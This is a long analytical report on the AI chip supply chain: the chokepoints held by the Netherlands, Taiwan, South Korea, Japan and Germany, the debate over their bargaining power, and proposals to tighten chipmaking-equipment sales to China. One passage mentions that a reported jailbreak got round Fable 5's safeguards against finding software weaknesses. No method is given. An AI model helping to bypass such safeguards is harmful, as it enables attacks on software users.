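# Critical positions in the AI chip supply chain outside the United States and China

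## How an AI chip is made and which countries supply each step

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial-intelligence models need, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre chips are the best-known examples, and Google designs its own, called the TPU. The accelerators that companies and governments have installed make up the world's AI compute, which limits how large a model anyone can train and how many people can use it.

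No country makes AI chips alone. Nvidia is American, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures its accelerators with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory that sits beside the processor. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what China can buy along this chain, and much of the effect depends on what firms and governments in the other countries do. Analysts disagree about whether the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany gain power of their own from these positions or only add to Washington's. They also disagree about whether tighter limits on sales to China protect these positions or weaken them by giving Chinese firms a reason to build replacements. Both questions depend on how hard each country's contribution is to replace.

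In *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025) counted about 70 countries in the trade in chips, chip materials and chip machinery in 2022, which was worth roughly $1.2 trillion. Only nine of those countries consistently ranked among the top three suppliers of any product. These figures understate the concentration in AI chip supply, because customs categories do not separate AI processors from ordinary ones.

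Nvidia sells Rubin, its newest data-centre accelerator, in a rack-sized computer alongside its own central processor, Vera. The company made its first volume shipments of these racks in its third quarter, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, from November 2026.

### Design and masks

Engineers first describe in code what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns that description into a layout that sets the position of every wire and transistor (the tiny switches that do the computing). Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, so nobody could draw it by hand. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other firms. Vera uses customised Arm cores, according to HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s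 Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. Arm is a British company with a Japanese owner.

Nvidia has no chip factory. Hillrichs and Wölfl explain that intellectual property law protects a chip's layout, so a designer can hand it to an outside manufacturer, called a foundry, without losing the rights to it. This greatly lowers the cost of entering the design business. The United States is strongest at the design stage. It has 51% of chip design and 68% of electronic design automation (EDA) and licensed designs, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks*, a trade-press summary of figures from a think tank, an industry association and a consultancy.

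The layout next goes to a mask maker. A photomask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens of them. In about 2021, Japan had 53% of the market for advanced photomasks, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

### Building the circuit on the wafer

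Fabrication starts from a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, and adds the circuit layer by layer. For each layer the factory, or fab, runs much the same cycle:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material over the wafer.
2. A machine that the trade calls a track coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it.
3. A lithography scanner projects a shrunken image of the mask onto the resist. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
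4. The track develops the resist, which leaves the pattern standing on the film.
5. An etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining resist.
6. For some layers an implanter fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity.
7. A polishing tool flattens the surface so that the next layer prints in focus.

Taiwan does this work for Rubin, but mostly with other countries' machines. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown calculated 2024 market shares from the revenue that toolmakers report to a market-research firm. American companies had 61% of sales of deposition tools, 59% of dry etching tools (the kind that the most advanced chips need) and 60% of polishing tools. Dutch companies had 79% of lithography sales and Japanese companies had 17%. Japan's strongest position is in the tracks, where Lin estimated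 that Tokyo Electron and Screen had a combined 96% share, again using data from about 2021.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography scanners. According to Maremonti (2026), in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the machines depend on two German companies, Zeiss for the optics and Trumpf for the high-power laser amplifiers.

TSMC makes Rubin on its N3P process, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. N3P belongs to the "3-nanometre" generation, a label that no longer matches the length of anything on the chip. Each accelerator contains two dies, which are bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Each die measures around 800 square millimetres, about the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure.

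The size of a die strongly affects its cost and which foundries can make it. The usual estimate of how many whole dies of area *S* fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is π*d*²/4*S* − π*d*/√(2*S*). A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, enough for 32 accelerators with two dies each if every die worked, but many do not. The simplest model of yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) assumes that defects are scattered at random with density *D*, which leaves a fraction e^(−*SD*) of the dies without any. At an illustrative density of one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, which is not TSMC's figure, about 45% of Rubin-sized dies would be flawless, against 90% of phone-sized dies of 100 square millimetres. Designers reduce the loss by including spare circuits, so that a die with a fault in one of them can still be sold. Even so, an inexperienced foundry wastes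 far more silicon on big AI chips than on small ones.

This helps to explain TSMC's lead. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned 72.5% of global foundry revenue, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TrendForce also found that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre capacity was fully booked. Production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated. According to Maremonti, Taiwan makes more than 90% of them, including virtually all the processors that train AI models.

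Intel and Samsung have technology nominally comparable to TSMC's. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. Those devices were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and selling small chips is weak evidence that a foundry could make Rubin-sized dies in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share* still lists better yield on the 2-nanometre process as Samsung's major target.

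### Memory, packaging and testing

While TSMC works on the processor, other companies make its memory. Each Rubin package holds 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest version of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack HBM chips and place them beside the processor to shorten the distance data travel. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and the American firm Micron's at 18%. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so market share can shift quickly between SK Hynix and Samsung while South Korea's total changes little. Most of the revenue in these figures came from HBM3E, the generation before Rubin's, so they are an uncertain guide to who supplies Rubin.

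Supplier shares of HBM differ from those of DRAM, the broad class of working memory to which HBM belongs. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that Samsung led the DRAM market with 38% in the third quarter of 2026, followed by SK Hynix at 29%, Micron at 21% and China's CXMT at 9%. In HBM, SK Hynix ranks ahead of Samsung, and CXMT is not among the three suppliers in Counterpoint's HBM series.

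Once the wafer is finished, testers probe it to find the working dies, and a saw cuts it up. The dies are then packaged. Hillrichs and Wölfl note that companies outsourced packaging before any other step because it needed relatively low-skilled labour. AI accelerators need more advanced packaging, which has become scarce. TSMC's CoWoS process, for example, joins the two Rubin dies and their memory closely in one unit. Zeng (2026) reported in *Foundry 2.0* that TSMC had raised its target for CoWoS to 125,000 wafers a month, compared with 165,000 for its whole 3-nanometre output. When TSMC runs short of capacity, other companies take some of the work. The Taiwanese packaging companies ASE and SPIL picked up overflow orders for AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, according to SemiMedia, a trade news site.

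The package also needs a substrate, the small, densely wired board on which the silicon sits. Nvidia buys substrates from Kinsus, whose plant is in Taoyuan, Taiwan, and from Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes them in the South Korean cities of Sejong and Busan. It also recently made commitments to Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan. To secure packaging from companies other than TSMC, Nvidia is paying SPIL to expand in Taiwan and has signed agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, an American company, for capacity in Arizona and South Korea. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes these deals as reservations at nearly every stage of the chain through 2028. Nvidia's willingness to pay in advance suggests that it could not easily switch to other suppliers.

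Testers then check the complete package for faults introduced when the parts were joined. Probing the dies before packaging matters because one bad die would waste the good memory joined to it. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese company, has tested Nvidia's chips for more than two decades.

Assembly into servers and racks comes next and again involves more countries. NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), an interview with its head of operations, Deb Shoquist, lists the Taiwanese companies Foxconn and Wistron among the main manufacturing partners, and the American companies Coherent and Lumentum for optical parts. The American firm Amphenol's factory in Vietnam makes a cable cartridge with 1,500 small cable legs, to a standard of less than one defective part per million.

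Nvidia's Shoquist spends six weeks a year visiting partners in Taiwan, China, Korea, Vietnam and the United States. These trips don't include the Netherlands or Germany, because TSMC and the memory makers, rather than Nvidia, buy the lithography machines. The Dutch and German contributions are one or two purchases further back in the supply chain, so Nvidia's customers would hardly notice them until supplies stopped.

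### What makes a step a chokepoint

Only some of these steps give their suppliers power over the others in the chain. Such a step, called a chokepoint, must have few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way round it. Few substitutes means that a customer who loses the supplier cannot place the same order elsewhere. High barriers to entry mean that a newcomer could not fill the gap within a few years, however much money a government gave it. The third condition fails if engineers can redesign the chip or the process to do without the missing item, because the supplier's refusal then hinders them but does not stop them.

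EUV lithography comes closest to meeting all three. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines. Each contains up to 700,000 components from roughly 800 suppliers, according to Maremonti, so a competitor would have to reproduce the supplier network as well as the machine. Chipmakers can partly work around EUV with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. China's SMIC has reportedly used them to make 7-nanometre chips, as Lin notes, but this method requires extra exposures and lowers yield. How far chipmakers can advance without EUV is one of the main disputes over controls on China.

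A large market share is not enough to make a country's position critical. In Lin's data, Japanese firms had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around the fab. That is a larger share than the Netherlands has of lithography as a whole. But wafer handlers are relatively simple, and companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China make them too. If Japan refused to sell them, fabs would face delays and higher prices while those other manufacturers expanded, so the threat would give Japan little leverage. China's lead in the simplest class of chip testers, with 69% of the market, is similar. CSET attributes it to modest technical barriers.

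AI processors are the one category of chip that Taiwan makes almost alone. China has a larger share of the world's total wafer fabrication, 24% to Taiwan's 18% in Evertiq's figures, but that total also includes cheap chips for cars and appliances, so it understates Taiwan's importance in AI chips.

### Shares by step

Market shares depend on how the market is defined and how companies are assigned to countries. TSMC's 72.5% is a share of revenue from making chips for other companies. Zeng expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that also includes packaging, testing and the factories of firms such as Intel that manufacture chips they design. Lin's and CSET's shares both use data from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Japanese-owned factory in Arizona would count as Japanese. CSET adds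 that market share is a lagging indicator and should not be used to measure a company's current capabilities.

The figures for tracks and photomasks are the oldest here, and are best read as orders of magnitude.

| Step | Leading firms | Country | Latest share, date and basis | Nearest rival elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | 51% of design for all chips; undated (Evertiq) | European Union, 10% |
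| Design software and licensed designs | Synopsys, Cadence | United States | 68% of both together; undated (Evertiq) | European Union, 25% |
| Advanced photomasks | Dai Nippon Printing, Tekscend | Japan | 53% of the market; about 2021 (Lin) | United States, 40% |
| Deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research | United States | 61% of revenue; 2024 (CSET) | Japan, 15% |
| Resist coating and developing (tracks) | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan | 96% of the market; about 2021 (Lin) | Germany, China and South Korea, with less advanced models |
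| Lithography tools | ASML | Netherlands | 79% of revenue; 2024 (CSET); 100% of EUV | Japan, 17%, none of it EUV |
| Dry etching tools | Lam Research, Applied Materials | United States | 59% of revenue; 2024 (CSET) | Japan, 29% |
| Polishing tools | Applied Materials | United States | 60% of revenue; 2024 (CSET) | Ebara (Japan); Hwatsing (China) is growing fast |
| Fabrication for other companies | TSMC | Taiwan | 72.5% of foundry revenue; second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce) | Samsung (South Korea), 5.9% |
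| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | 83% of the HBM market; second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint Research) | Micron (United States), 18% |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, SPIL, KYEC | Taiwan | 28% of the work on all chips; undated (Evertiq) | China, 30% of the same total; Amkor (United States) for AI packages |

The last row is the least informative because it covers all chip packaging. China leads by that measure, but Nvidia relies mainly on Taiwan for this step.

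### Three legal terms

Governments use positions like these as policy tools through export law, which covers much more than finished processors. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* treats high-bandwidth memory, design, and materials such as chemicals and gases as parts of the same advanced supply chain.

An **export licence** is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Once a government controls exports of an item to a destination, selling it there without a licence is an offence. The government can grant the licence, attach conditions, refuse it, or leave the application unanswered.

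The **de minimis rule** applies US export law to a product made outside the United States once US-controlled content exceeds a set share of its value. The threshold varies with the product and the destination. For some items it is zero, so a single controlled American part brings the product under US export law.

The **foreign direct product rule** goes further because it can cover a foreign product with no American parts if the manufacturer used specified US technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Advanced fabs everywhere use American deposition and etching tools, so a chip that never enters the United States can still need an American licence.

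## Do supplying countries have power of their own?

American export law applies to factories in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, but those countries' firms own the factories and the know-how. Writers on AI policy disagree about which matters more. Some argue that a country with a chokepoint can use it to bargain, especially for access to the most capable AI models, most of which come from American companies. Others argue that the chokepoints mainly add to American power, because the US government can direct what the suppliers sell.

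The dispute is about leverage, which Dylan defines in *Challenges to Chokepoints* as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions. (Dylan, who signs with a first name only, used to lead policy work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.) Profit is not leverage under this definition, because ASML could make the Netherlands very rich without enabling the Dutch government to change any decision in Washington.

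### The case for bargaining power

*Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), written by Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, sets out the most careful version of the argument. The European Union aims to make 20% of the world's advanced chips by 2030. Poitiers and Schenk think self-sufficiency is out of reach and want the EU to pursue "sovereignty through indispensability" instead, which means controlling things that other countries need and cannot get elsewhere.

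They expect this to help Europe in three ways. Other powers will need its cooperation, as Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography tools out of China. Europe will be able to threaten retaliation if another power cuts off something it needs. And countries that depend on European inputs will have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied. That interest works without any threat, while retaliation is far more demanding because a government has to be ready to stop its own company's sales.

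Some writers would make that threat openly. According to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*, Frans Blom and Bernard ter Haar of the think tank DenkWerk proposed limiting ASML's exports to pressure the United States during the dispute over Greenland, the Danish territory that President Trump wants. A commentary from Bond University in Australia argues that "the US doesn’t actually control the most important lever in this contest."

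According to the same commentary, the Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in sales to China by going along with Washington. The commentary argues that The Hague accepted the loss because it assumed the United States was a reliable partner, an assumption now under strain. If so, the Dutch have never really tried to refuse, and their past compliance is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

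Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers (countries with large economies or important technologies that still cannot match the United States or China), says they should use their bottlenecks in the supply chain for a more modest purpose, to negotiate good terms for importing frontier models. He thinks they lack the capital, energy and chips to build such models themselves. Under long-term, government-backed agreements, which he calls "compute for access", a middle power would host data centres, and American developers would guarantee its government and firms the use of their models. The agreements should protect against steadily rising prices, reduced supply when compute is scarce, and a complete cut-off. He also says middle powers should negotiate jointly.

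Leicht's version does not require anyone to stop a shipment. It is difficult because the firms that sell the models do not buy lithography machines. A Dutch minister who wanted better access to American models would have to link two deals between different companies, and Washington would have to accept this.

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026) turns the fear behind these proposals into a five-year scenario. It begins with Europe holding 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States 80%. In 2029 Washington starts rationing frontier AI by country, and most of Europe loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. By 2031 ASML is "the only card Europe still holds", and the White House issues an ultimatum to get control of it.

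Control of ASML never wins any concessions in the scenario, though people cite the scenario as an argument for the company's importance. In 2028 the Dutch give in to American pressure over older machines and get nothing in return. Three years later Washington wants to seize ASML. The recommendations therefore aim for more leverage, through tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe and a coalition of the Netherlands, Germany and France with countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

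Frederike Kaltheuner found problems with both recommendations. The scenario's goal of 15% of global AI compute by 2031 amounts to 55 gigawatts, and Europe has roughly 2 gigawatts today. The new data centres would mostly run American models in partnership with American cloud companies, in exchange for guarantees of access. But the rationing in the scenario in 2029 is a routine American decision under scarcity, and she argues that no legal guarantee can prevent such a decision. Her objection also applies to Leicht's agreements, at least in a severe shortage.

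Another weakness of the coalition is that its members compete for the same chips. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and industrial data to keep some bargaining power, though it sees the most realistic opening in robotics and industrial AI. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) also favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Yet one of its own examples is a fight over a chokepoint between two obvious members of any chip coalition. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up domestic suppliers. ORF Middle East even advises both countries to regard reliance on a single controlled supply chain, ASML's, as a vulnerability. Countries that want an alternative to ASML will not be eager to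 help the Dutch use it as leverage.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

A real loss of access occurred the same week *Europe 2031* appeared. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most advanced technology, and also had a more capable model called Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive received on 12 June required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

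Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. The company said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop people using Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic thought the problem too narrow to justify recalling the model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* pointed out that American export controls had until then concentrated on the chips and tools behind AI, while this order restricted access to AI itself.

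The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day, nearly three weeks after losing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

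For anyone worried about dependence on American AI, the alarming part is that one letter took effect within hours and no foreign government had a say. Leicht calls a cut-off a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. Washington in effect cut countries off over a security flaw, without having any quarrel with them.

The episode is nearly useless as a test of leverage, though. American customers lost the models too, so the order did not single out allies. Washington wanted Anthropic to fix a security problem that neither the Dutch nor the Taiwanese government could have fixed. A chokepoint is some use against a government that wants something from the country that holds it, and in June Washington wanted nothing from the supplying countries.

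### The case that the power lies in Washington

Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, accepts that ASML is a real chokepoint but argues, for three reasons, that Europe cannot use it freely.

The first is the market, since less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe. The second is technology. ASML's machines contain German optics and precision parts from the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and an ASML division in San Diego builds the EUV light source. The third is law, because the Netherlands has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. Casteels adds that the Netherlands has restrained ASML only under American pressure. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls or have Washington impose them.

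He concludes that all three favour Washington, but he overstates this for the market. By his own account, ASML's largest customer is TSMC, and China provided about a third of ASML's revenue. Many of TSMC's orders come from American companies, so the United States does matter to ASML's sales, but mostly indirectly. The figures do show that the Netherlands has no home market to fall back on.

The point about technology is stronger, but it also applies to countries other than the United States. Washington could stop ASML's San Diego division from shipping light sources, but Germany could equally stop Zeiss from shipping the optics, and nobody describes Germany as controlling ASML. Either step would halt the machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips, so an American embargo on parts would soon hurt American AI companies. Dylan, who is also sceptical of Dutch leverage, describes a Dutch stoppage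 of EUV deliveries as "mutually assured destruction at best", a description that also fits an American stoppage.

Dylan attributes the American advantage over the Netherlands, in law and in the wider relationship between the two countries, to what Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, called structural power. Strange defined it as "the power to decide how things shall be done", as distinct from the power to make another state do something. Governments with structural power set the terms on which other states and companies deal with each other. American firms dominate chip design, and nearly every advanced machine contains chips designed with American software, so American rules apply almost everywhere in the chain. Dylan concludes that this gives Washington "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer each Dutch move with one that hurts the Netherlands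 more.

Strange's theory alone doesn't settle the matter. She thought knowledge-intensive work gives more power over production because it determines what others can make further down the chain. Lithography fits that description as well as chip design does. ASML's advantage rests partly on skills that engineers can learn only by working on the machines. The United States has an advantage of its own because ASML has important operations there, while the United States depends on the Netherlands for little besides ASML.

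guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, starts from sympathy with the idea of European chokepoints and lists five obstacles to using them:

1. ASML sells few EUV machines, to customers in a handful of countries, and keeps its lead by working closely with those customers. Cutting off one market would damage the business that makes the chokepoint valuable.
2. The Netherlands may have the stronger hand in lithography, but the United States has it in finance, cloud computing and defence. Owning ASML may have led larger countries to push the Dutch around more.
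3. A country that loses supply will work harder on substitutes, so the threat loses force once someone carries it out. Knowing this, the other side has less reason to believe it.
4. Western governments have little practice in directing private companies for strategic ends.
5. Founders may avoid setting up in a country that uses its successful firms in this way.

The list wrongly names China among the buyers of ASML's top machines; ASML says it has never shipped an EUV system there, Casteels reports. The first obstacle still applies to China, because ASML would lose its sales of older DUV machines. The third obstacle limits Dutch leverage over Beijing more than over Washington, because China is already trying to replace ASML, while an American replacement for EUV would take years to build. The first view is mainly about bargaining with the Americans, so the third obstacle weakens it less.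 The second obstacle is the most damaging for the Dutch, since no improvement in ASML's technology would remove it.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is also sceptical. *ASML's warning for Europe* (Blackman, 2026) reports his view that no region could steer AI merely by deciding who gets chips, because each holds too small a part of the supply chain. Fouquet has an interest in saying so, because governments that believed otherwise might start telling ASML whom to supply. His claim also covers the United States, so it only partly supports Casteels.

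### Europe and the Netherlands

Casteels accuses Poitiers and Schenk of conflating "Europe" with the Netherlands. Export licensing is a national power under EU law, and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time, so a chokepoint that looks European is in practice Dutch.

The charge is only partly fair. Poitiers and Schenk acknowledge that export controls are national, and they suggest a remedy modelled on the EU's rules for screening foreign investment. Governments would still make the decisions, but they would share information, consult one another and receive opinions from the European Commission. They also note that national services hold the intelligence on exports, which makes a fully European system hard to run. However, they infer from the American controls' need for Dutch cooperation that Europe as a whole has influence. That follows only if other European governments would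 back the Dutch when they had something to lose by it.

The EU's record of resisting American pressure over chip exports is discouraging so far. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument allows joint countermeasures when another country uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. In October 2023 Washington extended its export controls to older ASML machines that the Dutch government had chosen not to restrict. In *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, van der Lugt (2024) called this coercion and urged the EU to consider the instrument. She also reported that the largest member states had cared more about protecting their car industries from American subsidies, and had seen ASML as something to trade for that protection. The Dutch trade minister at the time, Liesje Schreinemacher, held that the instrument did not apply because the United States was not coercing a member state,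 and a motion to use it failed, according to Innovation Origins.

The same question applies to other countries. Taiwan and South Korea each have one government that can decide for the whole country, which makes a decision simpler, but neither has 26 partners that might share the cost.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan's test for when a middle power can really use a chokepoint has three parts:

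1. The leading power cannot easily substitute the asset.
2. Losing access costs the leading power more than it costs the holder.
3. The holder can withstand escalation for long enough, whether the leading power retaliates within the same supply chain or in another area such as finance or security.

ASML easily passes the first test, at least for EUV, but it probably fails the third, because the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan do too, so every important supplying country has the same weakness. Van der Lugt writes that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the talks over ASML, which is at least a hint of retaliation in another area.

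The second condition is hard to apply because Dylan does not say whether to measure losses in money or as a share of the economy. A halt in EUV deliveries would eventually cost the United States far more money than it would cost the Netherlands, because so much American investment depends on new AI chips. But the Dutch might well lose a larger share of their economy.

Comparing the two costs is also probably the wrong test, because each government weighs its own cost from a stoppage against what it would lose by giving way in the dispute. A threat is believable if the holder would rather bear the stoppage, and it succeeds if the leading power would rather give way. A small country can therefore make a believable threat that would hurt it more than its opponent, if it has enough to lose by giving in.

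How the Dutch government handled the disputes over ASML's sales to China is a poor guide to what European governments would do over Greenland or a permanent loss of frontier AI, where they would have much more at stake. The Dutch government was defending part of ASML's revenue, and stopping EUV deliveries to defend it would have cost more than it saved. The US government regarded the same dispute as a matter of national security. The Dutch therefore had little reason to threaten anything.

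In 2025 China used a chokepoint to make the Dutch government back down. The dispute was over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes older, simpler chips. According to Bruegel, the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets after the company began moving know-how to China, and a court removed its chief executive. Nexperia makes chips in Hamburg and sends them to China for cutting and packaging, and Beijing responded by blocking their export back to the EU. European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

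Packaging simple chips is much easier than building an EUV scanner, and other countries can do it, but not within weeks. That delay gave China leverage, and China could also absorb any Dutch response. The case suggests that the size of the country holding a position, and the time a customer needs to find another supplier, can matter more than technical uniqueness. This is a disadvantage for small countries that make highly advanced machines, although nobody can replace ASML quickly either, which helps the Dutch.

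### Evidence that would decide between the views

Dutch compliance fits both accounts, because a government would sign whether it agreed or was unable to refuse. Evidence from inside the American government would be more useful. If officials dropped or softened a plan because they feared losing a supplier, the first view would be much stronger. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their talks over ASML to find out whether this happened. Those interviews can tell us little about Taiwan or South Korea, and an American AI company would feel the loss of their products sooner.

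An open Dutch refusal would be a clearer test. Suppose the MATCH Act passed, the 150 days ran out, and the Dutch government still allowed ASML to service machines in China. Casteels would be right about where the decision is made if ASML stopped anyway for fear of American penalties, and wrong if ASML continued and the United States gave way. If Congress weakened the bill so that this situation never arose, the evidence would be ambiguous, because American companies also lobby Congress and might have brought about the change.

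A comparison between countries would test whether chokepoints bring better access to AI. If chokepoints do, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan should get better terms for frontier models than countries of similar wealth and closeness to Washington that supply nothing critical. They might get exemptions from the next restriction, larger guaranteed allocations in a shortage, or earlier use of new models. The June 2026 order covered every foreign national, with no exception for citizens of the countries whose machines, factories and memory the models depend on.

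## Should sales to China be cut further?

Chinese chipmakers have never received an EUV machine, but they can still buy many of ASML's older DUV immersion machines, which print with 193-nanometre light through a film of water. The MATCH Act would end most of that trade. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual US defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The bill's supporters and its European opponents both want ASML and its peers to stay ahead of Chinese toolmakers, but supporters think sales to China erode that lead, while opponents think the revenue funds it.

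### The case for closing the gaps

The main complaint is that machines from allied countries let China make the AI chips that Washington wants to deny it. The fullest version is in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) by FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that has endorsed the bill. The group says that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used them to make advanced processors through multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several exposures. It calls these machines "the single most controllable choke point in China’s AI supply chain" because few companies make them and they need constant servicing. It argues that without servicing, Huawei's existing fleet could be obsolete within a few years.

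*The Economist* opposes the bill, but its figures partly support this complaint. In an article carried by the Hindustan Times in December 2026, it reported that Chinese yields on advanced chips are only about 40%, against the usual 80%, and that China's chipmakers may be unable to print finer features with the machines they have. At half the usual yield, a fab must process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips, and multiple patterning adds exposures to each wafer. China's output of AI chips therefore depends heavily on how many scanners it owns, and a ban on new ones would limit that output even if the chips have already stopped improving.

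FDD Action also objects to the current American rules because they mostly restrict sales to named companies, and Chinese buyers can evade them by ordering through front companies. A ban on sales to all of China would remove that loophole, but it would also cover factories that make cheap chips for cars.

Some supporters of further cuts describe the gap inaccurately. *PRIMER* (2026), from the Vandenberg Coalition, an American foreign-policy group, complains that allies buy technology and resell it to China. But ASML designs and builds its own scanners, although they contain some American parts, and the Dutch government has restricted sales of the company's best DUV machines since 2023.

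The sponsors also make a fairness argument. FDD Action says that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, and that the bill would put them on an equal footing. Looser American rules would do that too, so fairness alone doesn't justify tighter ones. American companies also still do substantial business in China. *The Economist* reports that Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue there than ASML, whose share was 19% in the first nine months of 2026. The comparison is rough because the two companies sell different machines.

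John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor who chairs the House committee on China, thinks ASML will lose the Chinese market whatever Congress does. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that he told a Dutch newspaper Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out. If he is right, a ban costs ASML only the sales it would have made before then. Those sales would be worth far more if ASML had ten years left in China rather than two, and a ban might lead China to replace ASML sooner.

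### A narrow supply chain and future limits on AI

Some AI governance researchers want to limit the spread of chipmaking machines so that governments could still slow or halt AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. This reason does not depend on the United States staying ahead of China. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose this ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

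Barnett considers an international agreement to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing. Governments would have to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what the chips were doing, and track new chips from the factory. Tracking new chips is manageable today because few fabs make high-end AI chips. If many countries had such fabs, inspectors would have far more places to watch, and Barnett expects that the spread of fabs would be difficult to reverse. He therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, he says, governments should let the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspection later.

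*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chip supply chain with the nuclear trade. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The paper proposes a treaty that would let countries import the most advanced chips only if international inspectors had certified their rules on frontier AI.

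A narrow supply chain gives less control over AI as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 3,700 in three years. A stock of chips too small to worry about now could then be enough to train that model, so Barnett would also restrict some research.

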